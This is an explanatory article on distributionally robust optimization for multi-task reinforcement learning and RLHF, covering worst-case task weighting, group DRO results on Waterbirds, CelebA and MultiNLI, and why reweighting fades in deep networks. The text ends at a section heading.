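# Distributionally robust optimization in reinforcement learning: worst-case weighting for multi-task training and RLHF

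## What worst-case weighting means

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision, or a model's parameters, when the probability distribution of future data is not known exactly. The user specifies a set of plausible distributions, called the ambiguity set, and looks for the decision or parameters that minimize the largest expected loss over that set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

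DRO combines stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programming minimizes the expected loss under a single distribution, which it assumes is known. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and minimizes the loss in the worst single outcome, which can make its decisions needlessly cautious. Like stochastic programming, ordinary machine learning minimizes an average loss, in this case the mean over the training data. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimization, and a plainer name is average-loss training.

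### A good average and a failing task

Suppose a language model writes summaries, writes code and solves arithmetic problems, and its loss on each task is the share of answers it gets wrong. The loss is 0.2 on summaries, 0.5 on code and 0.9 on arithmetic. If summaries make up 90% of the data, code 8% and arithmetic 2%, the average loss is 0.238. The model is right about 76% of the time overall, even though it fails 90% of arithmetic problems. Training on the average does little to improve arithmetic, because halving the arithmetic loss from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers the average by only 0.009, the same amount as reducing the summary loss from 0.20 to 0.19.

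Real classifiers show the same pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. It reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender.

Write $L_i(\theta)$ for the expected loss on task $i$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $p_i$ for that task's share of the data. The two objectives are then

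$$\text{average-loss:}\;\; \min_\theta \sum_i p_i L_i(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{worst-case:}\;\; \min_\theta \max_i L_i(\theta)$$

The worst-case objective does not depend on each task's share of the data, so a rare task counts as much as a common one. In the example, the objective equals 0.9, and only progress on arithmetic can lower it. When the tasks are fixed groups in the data, minimizing this objective is called group DRO.

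Switching from average-loss training to a worst-case objective can raise the average loss, as a model with one parameter illustrates. Let the losses on two tasks be $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, with 90% of the data from the task whose loss is $\theta^2$. Average-loss training gives $\theta = 0.1$, where the losses are 0.01 and 0.81 and their average, weighted by the data, is 0.09. The worst-case objective gives $\theta = 0.5$, where both losses are 0.25. The largest loss falls by more than two thirds, but the average nearly triples. The size of this tradeoff depends on the tasks and the model, and there may be no tradeoff if the model is large enough to do every task well.

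### From the worst task to a set of weights

DRO methods rarely work with the maximum over tasks directly. They use an equivalent form:

$$\max_i L_i(\theta) \;=\; \max_{q}\; \sum_i q_i L_i(\theta), \qquad q_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i q_i = 1$$

The equality holds because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, and equals it when that entry has all the weight. For losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, equal weights give 0.533, weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give 0.71, and full weight on arithmetic gives 0.9. In linear programming terms, the sum is linear in $q$, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of allowed weights, and each corner puts all the weight on a single task.

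The weighted form is useful because weights can change gradually, whereas the worst task can change abruptly. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, list three problems with putting all the weight on the current worst task. The objective has kinks where one task overtakes another as the worst, which destabilizes the optimization. An update aimed at one task is not guaranteed to improve the others. If the weights also determine how much data is collected from each task, the learner soon has too little data on the neglected tasks to estimate its performance on them.

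For any fixed model, putting all the weight on the task with the highest loss maximizes the weighted loss, but training usually needs weights spread over several tasks to reach the worst-case optimum. In the one-parameter example, full weight on the task with loss $(\theta-1)^2$ would drive the model to $\theta = 1$, where the loss on the other task is 1. Equal weights lead to $\theta = 0.5$, which is the worst-case optimum.

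### How the weights move

Training alternates between two updates. The model takes a gradient step to lower the weighted loss $\sum_i q_i L_i(\theta)$, and the task weights $q_i$ shift toward the tasks with high loss. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) describes this as a game in which a model player minimizes the weighted loss and a weight player maximizes it, each using an online learning algorithm.

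The standard rule for the weights is the exponentiated-gradient update:

$$q_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_i \exp(\alpha L_i)}{\sum_j q_j \exp(\alpha L_j)}$$

The update rule multiplies each task's weight by $\exp(\alpha \cdot \text{loss})$, where $\alpha$ is a step size and the loss is that task's, then divides by the total so the weights sum to one again. The weights usually start equal, as in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023). In other fields, the rule is called Hedge, weighted majority or multiplicative weights.

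If the losses stay fixed, the multiplicative updates compound. With a step size of 0.1 and losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, equal weights become about 0.145, 0.265 and 0.590 after twenty rounds, and about 0.001, 0.018 and 0.981 after a hundred. They keep moving toward putting all the weight on the largest loss. Only a change in the losses can reverse this, and the model's learning should produce that change.

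A penalty can hold the weights in place instead. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(q\|u) = \sum_i q_i \log(q_i/u_i)$, which is zero when $q$ equals the base weights $u$ and grows as the two move apart. The weight player then maximizes

$$\sum_i q_i L_i - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(q\|u)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the weights sum to one, gives $L_i - \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{q_i}{u_i} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$. Solving for $q_i$ and rescaling yields a closed formula, which for equal base weights is the softmax function:

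$$q_i^* = \frac{\exp(\eta L_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\eta L_j)}$$

The constant $\eta$ is the inverse temperature. As it approaches zero, the weights become equal, and as it grows without limit, all the weight moves to the worst task. The table gives the result for the running example. Its last column measures how far the weights are from equal, and with three tasks this value is at most $\log 3$, about 1.099.

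| Inverse temperature | Summaries (loss 0.2) | Code (loss 0.5) | Arithmetic (loss 0.9) | Weighted loss | KL from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.265 | 0.590 | 0.692 | 0.155 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.981 | 0.892 | 1.001 |

At an inverse temperature of 2, arithmetic carries about four times the weight of summaries. Summaries still have a seventh of the total weight, enough for training to respond if the model begins to forget them. At 10, the ratio is about 1,100 to 1, and the model in effect trains on arithmetic alone. Its summaries may get worse for some time before their loss rises enough to increase their weight, and the weights can then swing sharply. The higher setting gives a closer approximation of the true worst case (0.892, against a true value of 0.9), but the lower one allows steadier progress on all tasks.

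In practice, the penalty and the gradual update are used together. Corrado and colleagues show that each penalized update with equal base weights is a weighted geometric mean of the old weights and the softmax weights, with exponent $\alpha/\eta$ on the softmax. A small step size $\alpha$ therefore moves the weights slightly toward the softmax weights, and a step size equal to $\eta$ moves them all the way in one update.

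Such procedures have convergence guarantees, but these are limited. They are based on regret, the amount by which a sequence of choices did worse than the best single choice in hindsight. *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) restates the classic result that the average regret of Hedge goes to zero over time. According to *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014), Freund and Schapire used regret in 1999 to show that Hedge approximately solves any zero-sum game, but only the average of the choices converges in their result. Sagawa and colleagues prove for group DRO that the error of the averaged model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps if the loss is convex. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, and for networks they rely on experiments.

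Problems with the losses also affect the weights. Multiplying every loss by ten has the same effect as multiplying the inverse temperature by ten, so tasks on different scales need rescaling first. Adding the same constant to every loss leaves the weights unchanged, but a high minimum loss on one task distorts them. Suppose the arithmetic answer key has so many mistakes that no model can get below 0.85, while a good model would reach 0.1 on code. Arithmetic would keep most of the weight even though its loss could barely fall any further. Many methods therefore compute the weights from an excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the loss that a reference model reaches on the same task. In this example, the excess would be 0.05 for arithmetic and 0.40 for code, so the weight would shift to code.

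### Three kinds of ambiguity set

Scarf's ambiguity set contained every demand distribution with a given mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share those two numbers, so such a set tends to include distributions that plentiful data would rule out. Three other kinds of ambiguity set are common in machine learning.

Group DRO's uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of known groups. If a clinic's X-rays come from three hospitals, the set contains every possible blend of their patients, including 100% from any one hospital, and nothing else. Sagawa and colleagues favour this set because it uses prior knowledge, through the choice of groups, to allow very large shifts between groups without allowing arbitrary shifts between individual examples. But someone has to name the groups, and training doesn't address shifts that can't be described as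 a change in the mix of those groups.

A divergence ball is defined without dividing the data into groups. It contains every distribution whose divergence from the training data stays below a chosen radius. For a survey with 1,000 answers, 50 of them complaints, a KL ball of radius 0.14 is just large enough to include a population in which complaints make up 20% instead of 5%. Distributions in the ball can give more weight to the existing complaints but can't include a complaint that nobody made. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) treats this exclusion of unseen outcomes as a defect. A large ball can also contain implausible distributions, which can lead to an overly pessimistic model. Dual formulas make it possible to compute the worst case without searching through the distributions in the ball.

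A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution that can be reached by moving the data no more than a set average distance, called the radius. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand and measure how much sand must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. With a year of daily temperatures and a radius of two degrees, an adversary may raise every reading by two degrees, or a tenth of the readings by twenty. Either way, the set now includes temperatures that were never recorded. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that the method reduces to average-loss training when the radius is zero and becomes classical robust optimization against the worst single outcome when the radius is large enough.

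The softmax weights combine two of these ideas. They define a mixture of known groups, and the KL penalty keeps that mixture within a ball around equal weights. With a suitable inverse temperature, the penalty gives the same result as a cap on the KL divergence.

### Policies, returns and preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. For a robot arm, an action might be a set of motor commands. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward often comes only when the answer is complete.

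Learners maximize returns but minimize losses, so worst-case methods need to convert returns into losses. Corrado and colleagues use the return gap, which is the target return on a task minus the policy's current return, or zero once the policy meets the target. A task stops gaining weight once its gap is zero.

Policy-gradient methods use sampled episodes to estimate how a small change in the parameters would change the expected return. They raise the probability of actions that led to more than a baseline return and lower the probability of actions that led to less. The difference between the return and the baseline is called the advantage. Many of these methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline.

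On-policy methods train on episodes from the current policy and discard each batch after using it, because episodes from an older policy would bias the gradient. The learner must therefore repeatedly decide how many new episodes to collect on each task, a decision that does not arise in the same way with a fixed dataset.

A reward for helpful or tactful answers is hard to write down, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from comparisons. Kuwata et al. (2026), in *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization*, trace this approach to Christiano and colleagues. Annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases this step on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring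 one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if one answer leads by one point, the probability of preferring it is about 73%. A policy-gradient method then tunes the language model to earn high scores, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model, and people often count it as RLHF too. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, its loss, which Pan et al. (2026), in *Curr-RLCER*, also state, is

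$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen reference model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Because each pair has its own loss, one can average the losses within each group of annotators and apply group DRO directly.

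Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that has no critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant choice for training reasoning models. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The "group" in the name is the set of answers to one prompt, not a group of people or a kind of task.

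### Two ways to apply the weights

A method can use its task weights in two ways. Objective reweighting multiplies each task's loss by that task's weight and leaves data collection unchanged. Adaptive sampling uses the weights as probabilities to choose which task the next data come from.

Suppose a batch has 300 answers and the weights are 0.145 for summaries, 0.265 for code and 0.590 for arithmetic. Objective reweighting might collect 100 answers from each task and multiply each task's average loss by its weight. Adaptive sampling would collect about 44 summaries, 79 pieces of code and 177 arithmetic solutions, and count every answer equally. Both procedures have the same expected gradient, $\sum_i q_i \nabla L_i(\theta)$, though the noise around it can differ. Corrado and colleagues observe that nearly all earlier DRO methods reweight the objective, whereas their own changes the sampling.

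## Group DRO on images and text

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets that each contain a spurious correlation, in which some attribute of the input predicts the label for most training examples but has no real bearing on it. A classifier that relies on this attribute fails on examples where the correlation doesn't hold.

### A bird and its background

Waterbirds, one of the datasets, was designed to contain a shortcut of known strength. Its images show birds cut out of existing photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds of an ocean, a lake or a forest. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

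Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives their sizes, though its table swaps land and water. The last column below shows how a classifier would do using only the background.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% |
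| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% |

The background rule, which ignores the bird, correctly classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and misclassifies the other 240.

The other two datasets already existed, and their shortcuts arose by accident. CelebA is the set of celebrity photographs from the previous section, with hair colour as the label and gender as the attribute. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so blond men are the smallest of the four groups, with 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used words like "never" and "nobody" for contradictions, so 76% of the second sentences with such a word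 are contradictions. The three labels, each with and without a negation word, make six groups. The smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs, is those where the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first.

### One step of the algorithm

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the finished classifier sees only the image or text. The training algorithm stores one weight per group and repeats four steps:

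1. Pick a group at random, with the same probability for each.
2. Draw a training example from that group and compute the model's loss on it.
3. Apply the exponentiated-gradient update to the weights, using this loss for the drawn group and zero for the others.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight.

Suppose the four Waterbirds weights are equal at 0.25, the step size is 0.1, and the algorithm draws an image of a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. That group's weight rises to 0.289, and the other three each fall to 0.237. The model then takes a gradient step at 0.289 times the learning rate. In practice, the authors use small batches of examples and add momentum to the model's updates.

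This is objective reweighting, since the weights don't affect which group comes next. But step 1 already favours small groups, because it picks each group with equal chance. A given image of a waterbird on land comes up about 62 times as often as a given image of a landbird on land, before the weights have any effect.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier group DRO algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration, was unstable in some settings. Their gradual update avoids this instability and changes the running time by less than 5%.

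### Accuracy with and without strong regularization

They fine-tuned pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, in three settings. In the standard setting, they trained until the network fitted the training data, which took up to 300 epochs (passes through the data). In the second, they added a strong ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large parameters. The usual coefficient for ResNet50 is 0.0001, and they raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In the third, they stopped training early, after one epoch for the image networks. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

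| Dataset | Setting | Average-loss training: average | Average-loss training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
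| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

In the standard setting, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. With strong regularization, it raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 79 points over average-loss training in the same setting and lowered average accuracy by at most 2.8 points. The table has no ℓ2-penalty row for MultiNLI because a stronger penalty either left BERT's worst-group accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

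The improvement requires both the worst-case objective and regularization that limits how closely the network fits its data. When the objective was the average loss, regularization lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. The drop was largest on Waterbirds, from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping.

### Why the weights stop working

In the standard setting, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. When every group's loss is close to zero, the average loss and the largest group loss are too, so the same network is nearly optimal for either objective.

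Group DRO has almost no effect when every group's training loss is near zero. If two groups have losses of 0.001 and 0.002 and the step size is 0.1, one update changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of about 1.0001. The gradients are also tiny, so reweighting them barely changes the model.

On CelebA, a model trained to minimize average loss classified 99.9% of the worst group correctly in training but only 41.1% in testing. A large network can memorize the 1,387 blond men in the training set individually and still use gender to predict the hair colour of new people. DRO uses only the training loss, which does not reveal this failure to generalize.

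A regularized network cannot fit every training example, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, average-loss training classified 97.6% of all training images correctly but only 35.7% of the worst group, while group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst group. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage on the worst group carried over to new images.

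On Waterbirds, group DRO was 17 points better than average-loss training on the worst group, even with 100% training accuracy. This does not fit neatly with Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that group DRO does no better once the network fits all its training data. Evidently, the weights used earlier in training can still affect the results after the network reaches a perfect fit.

Even with a strong penalty, small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. In the regularized Waterbirds model, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The authors therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. With $C = 2$, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The small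 group must then reach a lower training loss before the weight moves to other groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

### Fading weights in deep networks

A year earlier, *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) had reported the same weakness for fixed weights. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs this effect had disappeared for most weight ratios. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on individual images about as often as networks that differed only in their random initialization.

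The mathematics is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Let $s$ be the length of its parameter vector and $m$ an example's distance from the decision boundary, on the correct side. When $sm$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $\exp(-sm)$. Giving the example a weight $w$ changes this to

$$w\,e^{-sm} = e^{-s\left(m - \frac{\ln w}{s}\right)}$$

Giving an example weight $w$ has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by $\ln w / s$. For a weight of 256, that is 0.55 when $s = 10$ but only 0.0055 when $s = 1000$. If the data can be separated perfectly, a larger $s$ always lowers the loss, so $s$ keeps growing and the shift goes to zero. The boundary approaches the max-margin separator, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. That separator depends on the examples' positions, not their weights.

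The proof that inspired Byrd and Lipton covers linear networks, and they observed the same pattern in experiments with ordinary networks. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of how the effect of importance weighting fades during training.

The effect of the weights depends on how long and how freely the network trains:

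- An ℓ2 penalty preserves part of the effect, as the formula suggests, because it keeps $s$ from growing without limit.
- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, puts no such limit on $s$ and does not preserve it.
- Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, preserves some of it, for reasons the authors could not pin down.
- Fading can also take far longer than normal training. BERT usually gets three or four epochs of fine-tuning, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle.

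So the weights can work, but their strength depends on the penalty and the stopping time, and Byrd and Lipton object that nobody has a principled way to set either for a desired weighting. More recent work has not overturned their finding. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with similar results, though the effect early in training was too small to support firm conclusions. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) accepts that fixed weights do not change the solution that long training reaches, and argues that their benefit comes in the early iterations.

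Group DRO's weights change during training, so results about fixed weights don't necessarily apply to it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers any method that repeatedly reweights the training examples and lowers the weighted loss. Its argument starts with linear regression with more parameters than examples.

Suppose a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples with inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and targets 1 and 2. Each gradient is a multiple of its example's input, so after any number of steps the parameters have the form $a(1,0,0) + b(0,1,1) = (a,b,b)$. Only $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ fit both targets. Many other parameter vectors, such as $(1,2,0)$, also fit, but gradient descent from zero cannot reach them. The weights on the examples affect how fast $a$ and $b$ approach 1 but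 not where they end up, even if the weights change at every step.

Zhai and colleagues prove the general version and extend it to extremely wide neural networks with a squared loss. They also prove that linear classifiers converge to the max-margin separator under any such reweighting. In a demonstration, they trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

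A weak penalty does not help, because if the training loss of a regularized wide network still falls below some small $\epsilon$, its predictions are within roughly $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of those from plain average-loss training. On the six digits, all three methods still converged to the same parameters with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, they reached different parameters, but none fitted the training data any more.

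This agrees with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose regularization worked when it was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. On CelebA, group DRO's average training accuracy fell from 100% to 95.0% with the strong penalty and to 87.5% with early stopping. The theorems also don't rule out the 17-point gain on Waterbirds, because they assume a linear model or a very wide network, a small learning rate, weights that settle at positive values, and unlimited training. For classification with a wide network, they also require a penalty, because without one the parameters grow forever and the proof fails.

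The remaining disagreement is about early stopping. Zhai and colleagues concede that it lets reweighting beat average-loss training on some easy tasks, but they cite two large benchmark comparisons in which such methods mostly failed to do so on realistic problems. This evidence is limited to those benchmarks, and their theorems, which assume training never stops early, do not explain it.

They suggest more training data or a better pretrained starting point, since both change the endpoint. Another option is a loss that falls more slowly than an exponential. If the loss is $1/(sm)^k$ for large $sm$, then a weight $w$ gives

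$$\frac{w}{(sm)^k} = \frac{1}{\left(s \cdot m / w^{1/k}\right)^k}$$

With $k = 2$, a weight of 4 makes the example count as if it were at half its true distance, and this effect no longer fades as $s$ grows.

Some training setups avoid the problem. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting when only the last layer of a network is retrained and the network's features cannot separate the data perfectly. The model then has to make some errors, as in the regularized experiments, and weighting the loss changes which ones it makes.

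### Balancing the groups instead

Group DRO's gains might come from giving every group equal importance, which doesn't require changing the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by drawing equal numbers of examples from each group, without weighting them. Idrissi and colleagues later repeated the comparison and added a cruder method, group subsampling, which discards data until every group is as small as the smallest. Both teams tuned each method and selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

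| Study | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Average-loss training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Equal draws per group | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Average-loss training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Equal draws per group | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
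| Idrissi and colleagues | Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |

In the original study, drawing equally from each group was enough to produce more than 85% of group DRO's gain on the two image datasets. In the later study, the differences between the balancing methods and group DRO on those datasets were within the variation between runs. The same was true on a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments. Equal draws reached 72.0% on it, compared with 69.9% for group DRO.

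Average-loss training also did far better in the later study, and Group DRO's lead over it on CelebA shrank from 41 points to 7. Idrissi and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and penalties together, while the earlier search varied little besides the penalty and stopping time, so some of the original gap probably came from a poorly tuned baseline.

MultiNLI is the clear exception, with group DRO more than 8 points ahead in both studies. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut there is mild. Only about 7% of the second sentences contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn other features anyway, and making all six groups count equally does more harm than good. Sagawa and colleagues found that drawing equally from every group overemphasized the rare group to the detriment of the others. Group DRO's changing weights can avoid this, because a group's weight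 stops growing relative to the others once its loss is no longer higher than theirs.

A limited theoretical argument also supports changing the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights makes the worst-case optimum a minimum of the weighted loss as well. When the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample, which has two data points and one parameter, a compromise value keeps both losses at or below 0.6, but every fixed weighting has its minimum at a value where one of the losses is 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them means solving the DRO problem first. Simple choices such as equal weights can still come close, as they do on Waterbirds.

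Subsampling is the more surprising rival to group DRO, since on Waterbirds it discards 95% of the data and trains on 224 images, 56 from each group. It was also the only method that lost little accuracy with little regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues used only a weak penalty and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by an average of 1.5 points for subsampling, 12 for equal draws and 10.3 for group DRO.

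The max-margin result explains why, since a positive weight cannot change which examples lie closest to the boundary but deleting examples can. Byrd and Lipton had already seen that subsampling a class changed their networks' predictions when weighting did not. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to balance the groups can lower a max-margin classifier's worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that if so little data is enough, either the benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods fail to use the rest of the data.

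Work from 2025 mostly supports subsampling over weighting. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that balancing groups by repeating or upweighting examples caused large drops in worst-group accuracy during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Subsampling was also consistently the best way to balance the data on CelebA when retraining only the last layer. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a weight for each example and outperforms group DRO with fewer group labels, which suggests that training the whole network on weighted data may be unnecessary.

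Group DRO has nevertheless remained a standard baseline. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists Group DRO's worst-group accuracy as 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, close to the best figures from 2019.

### Dependence on group labels

All these results assume that the training groups are the right ones. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO with only roughly correct groups on CelebA. They replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four attributes with no special link to hair colour, such as smiling and eyeglasses, which gave 64 groups instead of four. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups. Average-loss training under the same penalty reached 37.8%.

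Lipstick correlates strongly with gender in these photographs, so this was a fairly easy test. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared more groupings on four datasets, using both group DRO and resampling. Some groupings raised worst-group accuracy, but others lowered it below that of a model with no correction.

Group labels matter even more for choosing a model than for training it. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require them, group DRO lost 14.9 points of worst-group accuracy and subsampling lost 10.4. The Waterbirds validation set makes selection easier than usual because each kind of bird is split equally between land and water. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set.

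Many shortcuts have no label because nobody has noticed them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models on spurious correlations from many settings, and the best model scored 37.9%. Group DRO could not have been applied directly to such errors, because it requires the misleading attribute to be identified before training.

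## Worst-case training without group labels

Many datasets lack the group labels that group DRO needs for training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that practitioners will often have to create the labels first, by hand or with an automated tool. An online service may not ask users for demographic information, or may not know in advance which groups it will serve badly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposed a form of DRO for this situation that needs only a lower bound on the size of the smallest group.

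### How a badly served group shrinks

Hashimoto and colleagues consider a service that regularly retrains its model on data from its current users. Users who get poor predictions leave, so their group has less weight in the next round of training. The new model may then serve the group's remaining members even worse.

Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $R_k$ their average loss. User numbers follow

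$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of new users per round. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 new users a round, and the fraction who leave equals the error rate. With an error rate of 20%, each group settles at 5,000 users, because 1,000 then leave every round. If the error rate for one group rises to 50%, that group shrinks to 2,000 users, and its share of the data falls from 50% to 29%.

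Groups that start out equal can also become unequal. Suppose half the users have the value −1 and half have the value 1, the model predicts the mean of its data for everyone, and the loss is the squared error. A prediction of 0 gives both groups a loss of 1. But Hashimoto and colleagues show that this balance is unstable if a fraction $\exp(-\text{loss})$ of users stays each round. With a split of 51% to 49%, the prediction moves to 0.02, which lowers the larger group's loss to 0.960 and raises the smaller group's to 1.040. The next split is about 51.1% to 48.9%. The imbalance grows by about 10% a round at first, and eventually the model predicts the mean of one group alone.

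They also simulated a linear classifier serving two equal-sized groups, where a single boundary could work well for both. Training on average loss gave similar, high accuracy on both groups at first, but on most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

### The mean of the worst losses

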